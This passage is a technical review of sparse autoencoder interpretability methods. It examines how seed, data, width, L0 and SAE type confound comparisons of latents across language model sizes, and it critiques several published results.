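GPT-2 and Pythia 160M have the same hidden size, so dictionaries of equal width also have equal expansion factors, but they would still not be equally reproducible. The jump for Pythia at 64K is also specific to that layer, since at layer 4 the unstable share fell from 10.9% to 4.9% over the same step. Dead latents are one possible cause of such a jump, because a latent that dies early stays close to its random starting direction.

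These percentages aren't comparable with the 42% for Pythia's MLP, because they come from a different part of the model and the matching uses only decoder directions. In GPT-2, one-to-one and many-to-one matching gave almost the same set of matched latents, as one would expect for SAEs of equal width on the same model.

Raising $k$ from 32 to 80 in GPT-2 increased the unstable share from 5.3% to 11.8% and lowered the stable share from 61.9% to 49.9%. A researcher who scales L0 with hidden size, or who raises L0 in the larger model to match reconstruction error, may therefore make that model's latents less reproducible and harder to match. Keeping L0 low is also risky, because too low an L0 made latents mix features in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's toy models, and several runs could reproduce the same mixture.

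The type of SAE also matters. In GPT-2, a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty and an L0 of 62 had 81% stable latents and 0.3% unstable ones, but it explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for a TopK SAE with $k = 64$. Matching latents from a ReLU SAE for one model with those from a TopK SAE for another would therefore mix two very different baselines.

### Why whole dictionaries can agree when latents don't

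In GPT-2, the directions of unstable latents were concentrated in fewer dimensions than those of stable latents, and the main dimensions were nearly the same from seed to seed. SAEs trained with different seeds evidently found the same region of the activation space but divided it up differently.

A simulation with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions shows how this can happen. Eighty features had directions of their own, and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, while a latent for one of the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. Many sets of directions describe a plane about equally well, and the starting weights determine which set an SAE learns.

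This may explain how Lan and colleagues could find similar arrangements across models while Paulo and Belrose found that over half of the latents in a single model had no match. It also means that the small model may still have the information represented by an unmatched latent in a large model. A better test would be to train a classifier on the small model's activations to predict when the latent fires, because the result wouldn't depend on how the small model's SAE divided the space.

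Unstable latents also contribute less to the reconstruction. Switching off a set of stable latents in GPT-2 reduced the explained variance and worsened the model's predictions far more than switching off four times as many unstable ones. A match rate that weights latents by their contribution would therefore usually be higher than one that counts them equally.

Another option is to remove most of the unstable latents before comparing models. Researchers pooled the latents from several GPT-2 SAEs, dropped near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new dictionary explained about as much variance as an ordinary SAE. Doing this for both models would leave fewer mismatches caused by the seed alone. However, this method requires several SAEs per model and may discard rare latents, which are less stable on average.

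### Training data

Seeds are only one source of variation. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens' worth of activations and matched each one with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They used Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared latent:

| Model | SAE type | Shared at 5M tokens | At 25M | At 50M |
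|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |
| | ReLU | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| | ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| | ReLU | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |

Reconstruction quality doesn't show this. With $k = 80$, the BatchTopK SAE for Qwen3-8B recovered 98.4% of the loss after 5 million tokens and 98.9% after 500 million. Two models' SAEs can therefore have the same reconstruction quality even if one dictionary is much further from settled.

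Gemma 2 2B's dictionaries settle faster than those of both the smaller and the larger model, so the speed doesn't follow the order of model size. The models come from different families, and all the Qwen SAEs had 64K latents while the other two models also had SAEs with 16K, so the table can't isolate the effect of size.

The shares may also overestimate how much independent runs would have in common. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched latents have the same position in both dictionaries, such as number 2,782. With thousands of positions, this is very unlikely unless the SAEs started from the same weights.

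They also prove that, with enough data, an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of the activations recovers the same directions as one trained on all of them. The proof assumes that there is a single best dictionary and that training finds it. At least one of these assumptions probably fails in practice, since the SAEs in the seed experiments were trained on identical data and still learned different latents.

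In the main GPT-2 setting, more training reduced the share of unstable latents until it levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion tokens. The public suites with known token counts used between 4 and 16 billion, so their latents should be much more stable than those in the table. For SAEs trained on few tokens, the amount of data may matter more than the difference between the models.

### The same model at two widths

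Changing the width adds another source of mismatch. In *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers*, Varadi, Marosi and Antal (2025) studied a model with six layers and 25 million parameters that generates molecules as strings of characters. They trained ReLU SAEs with 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 latents and looked for the closest match to each latent of a narrower SAE in a wider one. At layer 1, more than 80% of the latents in the 4,096-latent SAE had a match in the 8,192-latent SAE with a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with 55% to 65% at layers 3 to 5.

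This is high agreement by a strict cutoff, but several choices favour it. The matching is many-to-one and runs from the narrow dictionary to the wide one. A one-to-one rule in the other direction could match at most half of the latents. ReLU SAEs are also the most reproducible type in the seed experiments, and strings of atoms and bonds probably contain fewer kinds of pattern than ordinary text. Without two SAEs of equal width to compare, it isn't clear how much of the mismatch in the deeper layers comes from width. The drop with depth matters when comparing models of different sizes, because if one model's layer is relatively early and the other's is in the middle, the difference in depth alone could change the match rate.

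### The gap that a cross-size comparison must exceed

A comparison between a small and a large model needs at least three match rates: one between two seeds of the small model's SAE, one between two seeds of the large model's, and one between the two models. If these are 50%, 40% and 35%, then 65% of latents have no match in the other model. But 50% to 60% would have no match in a second run on the same model, so at most a small part of the mismatch is evidence that the models differ.

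All three rates must come from the same matching rule. Paulo and Belrose's cosine cutoff can't be applied between models, so the same-model rates must also be based on activation correlations, with the same text and filters. A study that matches by correlation therefore can't use their 42% as its baseline.

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall and colleagues) includes extra seeds for one setting in each group of SAEs, so a researcher can measure the same-model rate for that setting at several model sizes without training anything. Measuring the baseline at any other width or L0 still requires training new SAEs. Two seeds for each model also allow four cross-model comparisons instead of one, and the spread among them roughly shows how much chance affects the result.

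The original *Gemma Scope* can't provide such a baseline. Its developers told Paulo and Belrose that they had initialised every SAE with the same seed, so latents from two of its SAEs may match better than latents from independent runs would. Paulo and Belrose think the shared seed probably helped another team match latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2.

### One dictionary for several models

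Training a single dictionary on both models removes the need to match latents afterwards. Lan and colleagues mention two designs that do this, crosscoders (Lindsey and colleagues) and universal SAEs (Thasarathan and colleagues).

A crosscoder for models A and B reads both models' activations on the same token and computes one list of latents. A separate decoder for each model then rebuilds its activation from that list:

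$$f = \sigma\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{A} x^{A} + W_{\text{enc}}^{B} x^{B} + b\right), \qquad \hat{x}^{m} = W_{\text{dec}}^{m} f + b^{m}.$$

Each latent $i$ therefore has a direction $d_i^A$ in one model and $d_i^B$ in the other, and the hidden sizes needn't be equal. If both directions have a substantial length, the latent is shared. If one is close to zero, the latent belongs to the other model only. With an L1 penalty, and with weights $\alpha_m$ for the two models, the loss is

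$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \alpha_m \lVert x^{m} - \hat{x}^{m} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \left( \lVert d_i^{A} \rVert_2 + \lVert d_i^{B} \rVert_2 \right).$$

A crosscoder has one width and one L0 for both models, but these choices still affect the comparison. A latent for a shared feature reduces the error in both models, while a latent for an exclusive feature reduces it in only one. If the two models' errors have equal weight, the features are equally strong, and a TopK rule replaces the sparsity penalty, an exclusive feature has to occur twice as often as a shared one to reduce the total error by the same amount. A narrow crosscoder will therefore tend to contain mostly shared latents, and exclusive ones will appear as it gets wider, so the percentage of latents that belong only to the large model depends partly on the chosen width.

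The L1 penalty can produce the opposite error. If a latent has strength 1 and the feature has length $s$ in one of the models, the best length $n$ for that model's decoder direction minimises $(s - n)^2 + \lambda n$. This gives $n = s - \lambda/2$, or zero if $s$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, a feature with length 1 in the large model and 0.15 in the small one gets decoder directions of length 0.8 and 0. The feature would look exclusive to the large model, even though the small model also represents it, weakly.

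Researchers must also choose how to weight each model's error in the loss, and this choice matters most when the models differ in size. Squared error adds up over dimensions, so if every dimension had the same variance, an unweighted loss would give Gemma 3 27B, with 5,376 dimensions, 4.7 times the influence of the 1B model, with 1,152. The crosscoder would then use more of its latents for the larger model's features. Dividing each model's error by the total variance of its activations fixes this imbalance but brings back the problem of massive activations. By Delisle and Tan's figures for Pythia, an error that affected the same fraction of the variance outside the dominant direction would then count 1.8 times as much in the 160M model as in the 1.4B one. Dividing by only the variance outside the dominant direction would avoid this. Whichever weights they use, researchers should report the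 error for each model separately and check whether the share of exclusive latents changes with the weights.

Universal SAEs give each model its own encoder and decoder. The latents are computed from one model's activation, and the decoders use them to rebuild the activations of all the models. This is a stricter test of sharing, because latents computed from the small model must be informative about the large one. If latents from the large model rebuild the small model's activations well but the reverse works poorly, the large model probably represents things that the small one doesn't. Width, L0 and the weights still have to be chosen, and the design favours shared features even more strongly, since a latent that only one model can use doesn't help the other decoders.

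### Carrying latents over with a linear map

Model stitching starts from an SAE for one model and translates its directions into the other model's space. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, did this for Gemma 3. They ran the same text through two models and trained a map $A(x) = Wx + b$ to predict the larger model's activation on each token from the smaller model's. To translate a latent, they looked at how the output changes when its direction $v$ is added to the input:

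$$A(x + v) - A(x) = Wv.$$

The maps ran from layer 7 of the 1B model and layer 9 of the 4B model to layer 16 of the 27B model. Each layer is about a quarter of the way through its model. The researchers had separately fine-tuned the 27B model to describe a latent in words when they added the latent's direction to the model's activations. With the maps, the 27B model could also describe latents from the two smaller models.

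When each model described latents from its own SAE at about this depth, after training on 12,000 examples, the descriptions agreed with reference explanations for 19.6% of latents at 1B, 32.9% at 4B and 48.1% at 27B. The larger models may just be better at describing latents. Using the same 27B model to describe all the latents would remove that difference and make the sizes easier to compare, although errors in the maps would still put the smaller models' latents at a disadvantage.

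All the SAEs in this work had 256K latents. The map $W$ doesn't change that number, but it limits the latents' directions. Since $W$ takes 1,152 dimensions to 5,376, all 256K translated directions lie in a subspace of at most 1,152 dimensions, or 21% of the larger space. For the 4B model the limit is 48%. The translated latents can't capture anything the 27B model represents outside that subspace, however wide the small model's SAE is.

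To use a whole SAE on the larger model, a researcher also needs a map in the other direction. If $y$ is the larger model's activation, the reconstruction is

$$\hat{y} = A_{\uparrow}\left(\text{SAE}\left(A_{\downarrow}(y)\right)\right),$$

where $A_{\downarrow}$ maps to the smaller model and $A_{\uparrow}$ maps back. Part of the error comes from the two maps. Running them without the SAE in between gives an estimate of that part. The remaining increase shows how well the small model's dictionary describes what passes through the maps.

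The transferred SAE has the same width as the small model's SAE, so its expansion factor falls by the ratio of the hidden sizes. A TopK SAE also keeps its $k$. But L0 can change in a JumpReLU SAE, because its thresholds were tuned to real activations and the mapped ones may be weaker. Least-squares predictions usually vary less than the values they predict, so more latents would fall below their thresholds. L0 therefore has to be measured again after the transfer.

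The length of $Wv$ is also informative, because the map will probably shorten a latent's direction if the larger model has nothing corresponding to it. Meng and colleagues rescale every translated direction to a standard length, which suits their purpose but discards this information. A researcher looking for latents with no counterpart in the larger model should record the length before rescaling and compare it with the lengths of random directions under the same map. Massive activations can also distort these lengths, because the map's squared-error loss gives most weight to the directions with the most variance.

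## Reported differences between model sizes, checked against dictionary settings

The usual conventions can distort a comparison, as a constructed example shows. Model S has a hidden size of 1,024 and represents 10,000 features, while model L has a hidden size of 4,096 and represents 40,000. If both SAEs have 16,384 latents, the one for S can split features, while the one for L has to mix some or leave them out. This makes L look coarser, as in the earlier base64 example. If no latents are dead, both SAEs have the same number of live latents.

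With an expansion factor of 16, L's SAE has 65,536 latents, four times as many as S's. Four happens to be the true ratio here, but the count would be the same for any number of features in L:

| Features in L | True ratio of L to S | Ratio of live latents at equal width | Ratio of live latents at equal expansion factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 40,000 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 160,000 | 16 | 1 | 4 |

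Percentages can also mislead because the share of single-word latents can fall as the model grows, even when the number of single-word features stays the same. Suppose that 500 features in each model respond to a single word. They take up 3.1% of S's dictionary. At equal width, L's dictionary has room for 41% of L's features, so it might include 205 of the 500, which would be 1.3% of its latents. At equal expansion factor, it could include all 500, which would be 0.8% of its latents.

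### Single-word latents in GPT-2 and Gemma 2

*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller share of single-word latents in larger models. The share was 1.48% in GPT-2 Small, 0.47% in Gemma 2 2B and 0.14% in Gemma 2 9B. These latents respond to one word and its variants, such as "climbing", "climb" and "climber". To qualify, a latent's second-highest activation had to be at least 30% below its highest, and one complete word, not a fragment, had to fill at least 60% of the 20 tokens with the highest activations.

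The expansion factor fell too, from 32 to 7.1 and then 4.6. To estimate how much this matters, one can use the researchers' own test on GPT-2 Small, where the share rose from 0.8% at an expansion factor of 4 to 1.48% at 32. That is roughly the width to the power 0.3. A test on one model can't show whether the width itself matters or the width relative to the hidden size, so the table gives both predictions:

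| Comparison | Reported fall | Fall predicted from width | Fall predicted from expansion factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small to Gemma 2 2B | 3.1-fold | 1.1-fold | 1.6-fold |
| Gemma 2 2B to 9B | 3.4-fold | None | 1.1-fold |
| GPT-2 Small to Gemma 2 9B | 10.6-fold | 1.1-fold | 1.8-fold |

Dictionary size therefore explains only a modest part of the decline. Even if the larger prediction is correct, a sixfold fall between the smallest and largest models remains after accounting for dictionary size.

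Several other things change along with model size. GPT-2 Small has a ReLU SAE, and the Gemma models have JumpReLU SAEs. The description of the SAEs omits their L0, and *Gemma Scope* offers several L0 values at each width. GPT-2 and Gemma also use different tokenizers, which affects which latents meet the requirement that the word be complete. In GPT-2, this requirement alone cut the number of qualifying latents from 4,227 to 364. Cho and colleagues consider the step from 2B to 9B the cleanest comparison because those two models share a tokenizer, and they warn that three points can't establish the shape of a trend.

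The GPT-2 figure also depends on the activation data used. When the researchers exported the activations again and used the top 10 tokens, they found 164 latents instead of 364. That would lower the starting point of the trend from 1.48% to 0.67%, a bigger change than the one predicted from the expansion factor.

The definition of the percentage causes a more serious problem. The 1.48% for GPT-2 is the number of single-token latents in all 12 layers divided by the number of latents in one layer. As a share of the latents in all 12 layers, it is 0.12%. The 0.47% for Gemma 2 2B can't be the same kind of total if the paper's figure for that model's first layer, 0.50%, is comparable, because a total can't be smaller than one of its parts. If 0.47% is instead an average over layers, the matching GPT-2 figure is 0.12%, and the share rises from GPT-2 to Gemma 2 2B before it falls.

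The likeliest explanation is that the 0.50% comes from a second detection method, which the paper uses for its causal experiments. This method ignores activations and compares each latent's decoder direction with the model's token embeddings. A latent qualifies if its direction resembles one token's embedding much more than any other's. The following shares for the second method come from adding up the paper's counts by layer:

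| Model | Width | Expansion factor | Share by activations | Share by decoder direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 16,384 | 14.2 | Not given | 0.75% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | 7.1 | 0.47% | 0.62% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16,384 | 4.6 | 0.14% | 0.55% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32,768 | 8 | About 0.003% | 0.27% |

Measured by decoder direction, the share falls by a factor of only 1.13 from Gemma 2 2B to 9B, and the difference in expansion factor alone predicts 1.14. From Gemma 3 1B to Gemma 2 9B, the share falls by a factor of 1.38, compared with a predicted 1.41. The close match may be a coincidence, since the exponent used in the predictions comes from GPT-2 and the other detection method, but there is no clear effect of model size beyond the predicted effect of expansion factor.

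The second method also tends to hide differences. It accepts only latents whose lead over the next-best token is in the top 1% for their layer, so no layer can exceed 1%. In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, it accepted 158 latents at a width of 16K, out of a maximum of about 164, and 654 at 64K, out of about 655. The paper compares eight types of SAE at this layer, reports that the method accepted between 0.92% and 0.99% of latents for most of them, and concludes that the choice of activation function makes little difference. Those shares are too close to the 1% limit to support this conclusion. A firmer test of the size trend would use fixed cutoffs, count the same way in every model, and repeat the count at several widths.

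### The 46-fold gap between Gemma and Llama

Cho and colleagues also found single-token latents to be 46 times as common in Gemma 2 9B as in Llama-3.1-8B. The two models are similar in size, so this is a comparison between families, and the researchers attribute much of it to the SAEs. But the figure would be a poor measure even of that. It is exactly what one gets from 23 latents in a dictionary of 16,384 and a single latent in one of 32,768:

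$$\frac{23/16{,}384}{1/32{,}768} = 46.$$

If these were the counts, one more Llama latent would have halved the ratio. The greater width of the Llama dictionary alone doubles it.

The first detection method misses many single-token latents in *Llama Scope*. Cho and colleagues explain that converting the SAEs from TopK to a fixed threshold after training changed how the activations are distributed. The method requires the second-highest activation to be at least 30% below the highest, but the largest gap they report for *Llama Scope* is 17%, compared with 76% for *Gemma Scope*. The second method found 2,872 single-token latents in the same Llama SAEs. All of them fired on the expected token at least once in a sample of 4,096 sequences, and removing the latent lowered that token's score in 88% of cases.

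With the second method, the 46-fold gap shrinks to twofold, and the Llama share is higher than the Gemma share in the first four layers. The remaining gap comes from later layers and may also have a technical cause. The method compares latents only with the matrix used to read tokens in. Gemma uses that same matrix to predict tokens, but Llama uses a separate one, so the method could miss late Llama latents that promote a particular output word.

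### A size trend that depends on the SAE

The same paper contains a clearer example of a trend that disappears with different SAEs. Cho and colleagues removed a single-token latent and checked whether its token kept roughly the same rank among the predictions that can be read from that layer. They call this recovery. High recovery suggests that the removed latent wasn't essential because other latents carry the same information.

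| SAEs | Width | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's JumpReLU SAEs | 16,384 | 90.8% | 70.6% | 62.1% |
| Community BatchTopK SAEs | 32,768 | 68.4% | 68.0% | Not tested |

In the first row, models appear to depend steadily more on individual latents as they get larger. In the second row, the two smaller models are practically equal. Width can't explain the fall in the first row because all three SAEs have the same number of latents, but SAE type and training clearly can change the result. The step from 2B to 9B hasn't been tested with other SAEs. The paper concludes that differences between SAE families are larger than the effects of model size.

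Sparsity can also affect such measurements. For TopK SAEs with 18,432 latents on layer 1 of Gemma 2 2B, removing a single-token latent lowered its token's score by an average of 0.152 at $k = 25$ but only 0.036 at $k = 100$. JumpReLU SAEs showed no such trend for L0 values from 14 to 95. If a study used $k = 25$ for a small model and $k = 100$ for a large one, the difference in $k$ alone could make single latents appear four times as important in the small model.

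### Latents that take part in attention

As mentioned in the background section, *Beyond Activation Patterns* (Liu and Deng, 2026; later retitled *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*) reports that fewer latents had a clear computational role in Llama-3.1-8B than in Gemma 2 9B. The paper studies attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads, which compute a query for one token and a key for each token it can draw on. The better a key matches the query, the more attention its token receives.

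Liu and Deng used the model's weights to simulate attention between latents. For each latent acting as a query, they calculated how a head in the next layer would divide its attention among all the latents in the dictionary. A latent is a query specialist if, in at least one head, ten latents receive more than 95% of this attention. It is a key hub if, in at least one head, the ten latents that attend to it most give it more than 25% of their attention on average.

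| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 16,384 | 16,384 | 32,768 |
| Expansion factor | 7.1 | 4.6 | 8 |
| Attention heads per layer | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Query specialists | 39.54% | 53.82% | 9.75% |
| Key hubs | 2.90% | 6.15% | 0.85% |

Both versions of the paper, the first from February 2026, include an appendix with several possible explanations for the low Llama rates, none of them tested at another width. The Llama dictionary is wider, which would lower the percentages even if the counts were equal, but Llama also has fewer query specialists per layer, about 3,200 compared with about 8,800 in Gemma 2 9B.

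Another proposed explanation is feature splitting. Suppose a narrow dictionary has one latent with direction $x$, and a wider one replaces it with two latents whose directions are $\alpha x$ and $(1-\alpha)x$. The attention score of the first new latent with any key $j$ is then

$$s_{\text{split},\,j} = \alpha\, s_{\text{single},\,j},$$

so each new latent is less likely to pass a fixed cutoff. The derivation leaves out normalisation for simplicity, but the actual method rescales every direction to a standard size before computing its query. Since $\alpha x$ and $x$ become the same vector after rescaling, splitting of this kind wouldn't lower the score.

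Splitting could still matter if the new latents point in different directions. Suppose a general latent has a score of 15 with one key and 0 with the other 16,383, so it gives that key 99.5% of its attention. A more specific latent might point halfway between the general direction and a perpendicular one that doesn't affect the score. Its score with the same key would be 10.6, and the key would receive only 71% of its attention, so only the general latent would pass the 95% cutoff.

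According to the appendix, latents in a wider dictionary also face more competition for attention. If the extra latents attract as much attention as the existing ones outside the top ten, doubling the width lowers a top-ten share of 95% to about 90%. But Liu and Deng report that lowering the cutoff to 90% raises the Llama rate only from 9.75% to 11.71%. At a cutoff of 50%, the rate is still only 21.14%, far below Gemma's 53.82% at the stricter cutoff. Greater competition therefore explains little of the gap. *Gemma Scope* and *Llama Scope* include SAEs with 128K latents for every layer of these two models, so researchers could repeat the analysis at equal width.

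The two Gemma models already have SAEs of equal width, and here the larger model has the higher rates. But it also has twice as many attention heads, and a latent needs to pass in only one. If heads behaved independently, doubling their number would raise the share of query specialists from 39.5% to

$$1 - (1 - 0.395)^2 \approx 63\%,$$

which is more than the observed 53.8%. The same calculation for key hubs predicts 5.7%, close to the observed 6.15%. Heads aren't fully independent, but this is enough to make the comparison inconclusive. Reporting the pass rate per head would remove the problem. The number of heads can't explain the gap between families, since Llama has the most heads and the lowest rates.

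Another of the paper's results depends less on the choice of dictionary. Liu and Deng looked for latents that promote a coherent group of output tokens, such as different spellings of one word. In both Gemma 2 2B and 9B, such latents are common in the early layers, rarer in the middle and common again near the end. All layers of both models have SAEs of the same width, so differences in width can't produce this pattern, although L0 could still vary between layers. Making the criteria for identifying these latents much stricter or looser barely changed the pattern.

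The overall share of these latents is 24.0% in the 2B model and 25.6% in the 9B model. This similarity is weaker evidence because the researchers set each model's cutoffs at the median of one of its own layers. If every latent in the 9B model had become less coherent by the same proportion, the cutoffs would have moved with them and the share would have stayed about the same.

### When the larger model has the larger dictionary

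In the Gemma comparisons so far, the larger models had lower expansion factors. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SAIF*, compared two sizes of Gemma 2 where the larger model had the higher expansion factor. They used latents to steer a model, which here means making it follow an instruction that wasn't in its prompt. To find suitable latents, they compared activations on texts with and without an instruction such as "Translate the sentence to French", and chose the 15 latents that most often became active only when the instruction was present. They then added these latents' directions to the model's last-layer activations.

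Gemma 2 9B did slightly better than 2B on all five tasks, and the paper concludes that the method scales well with model size. However, the 9B dictionary had 128K latents and the 2B dictionary had 64K, which gives expansion factors of 37 and 28. The larger model had the larger dictionary by both measures, so model size, dictionary size, or both could have contributed to its better result.

The Llama-3.1-8B results are some evidence that dictionary size isn't decisive. With a dictionary of only 32K latents, an expansion factor of 8, the model performed about as well as Gemma 2 2B on French translation. It followed the instruction fully in about 30% of cases and at least partly in about 65%. But the larger model might be expected to do better, so the narrow dictionary could also have held it back.

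The fixed number of latents also complicates the comparison. In a test on French translation, steering hardly worked with fewer than five latents, worked best with 15, and got worse as the number approached 30. He, Zhao and colleagues note that splitting increases the number of latents needed. If the 128K dictionary splits an instruction into more parts, 15 latents may be too few for the 9B model, and its advantage could be larger than reported.

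*Gemma Scope* has SAEs with 16K latents for the last layer of both models, so an equal-width test needs no new training. The number of latents should be tuned separately for each model. The scores should also be compared with how well each model follows the same instruction in its prompt, because a larger model may simply translate better.

### Equal expansion factors when the number of targets is fixed

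*Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs on a model's unembedding rows instead of its activations. The model uses each row to calculate the score of one token in its vocabulary. The paper tested whether the reconstructed rows preserve the difference between two tokens' scores. A reconstruction succeeds if it favours the same token and its error is less than half the original difference.

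For Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, the success rate of the SAEs rises with model size. The paper also gives results for simpler methods:

| Method | 0.8B | 2B | 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 75.4% | 78.0% | 81.2% |
| Dictionary from k-means clustering | 58.5% | 59.6% | 61.9% |
| Combination of similar rows | 66.5% | 62.5% | 63.9% |

The main experiments use an expansion factor of 32 and $k = 256$, so dictionary width scales with hidden size. The 2B model gets 65,536 latents and the 9B model, with twice the hidden size, gets 131,072. The dictionaries reconstruct one vector per vocabulary entry, so if the three models share a vocabulary, the largest has more latents for the same number of vectors. For dictionaries trained on activations, one can argue that a larger model needs more latents because it may represent more features.

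However, the other settings don't all favour the larger model. Its SAE still uses only 256 active latents to reconstruct each row, even though the row contains 4,096 numbers instead of 2,048. The overall effect of the settings is therefore hard to predict without training SAEs of equal width.

The simpler k-means method uses a dictionary of 65,536 directions for every model. Its success rate rises by 3.4 percentage points from 0.8B to 9B, compared with 5.8 for the SAEs, and its confidence intervals for the smallest and largest models overlap slightly. The third method, also simpler than an SAE, builds each row from 128 similar ones without a learned dictionary, and it does worse on the 9B model than on the 0.8B model. These results are only a partial check, but they suggest that at least part of the SAEs' rise comes from their larger dictionaries rather than from a change in the models.

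### A result that survived changes in width and L0

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), which studies the short descriptions that language models write for latents, tested its main result more thoroughly. Its hierarchy of effects in Gemma 3 27B stayed the same with a much wider dictionary and with a higher L0.

The result holds for both 27B dictionaries, which have expansion factors of 3.0 and about 49, a range that includes the factors for the 1B (14.2) and 12B (4.3) models. The hierarchy in the 27B model is therefore unlikely to arise only because its original dictionary was too narrow. The test with a higher L0 also makes it unlikely that the result depends on the lower L0, where too few active latents might have caused features to mix.

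The check doesn't establish how large the effects are relative to those in other models. Suppose three effects in the 27B model measure 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 with the narrow dictionary, and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 with the wide one. Their order is the same with both dictionaries. But if the largest effect in the 1B model were 0.55, the largest effect in the 27B model would be stronger than that with the narrow dictionary and weaker with the wide one. The results would then support a claim about the order of effects in the 27B model, but not a claim that the largest effect grows with model size.

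The study also didn't vary the settings on the two smaller models or raise width and L0 together, although the earlier experiments on splitting found that the effect of width can depend on how many latents are active. Testing two widths and two L0 values on all three models would take 12 SAEs at each layer. The study used five of these combinations, and *Gemma Scope 2* has a similar grid for every model size, so researchers could run the other seven without training any new SAEs. They could then compare any remaining difference between the models with the variation between seeds.
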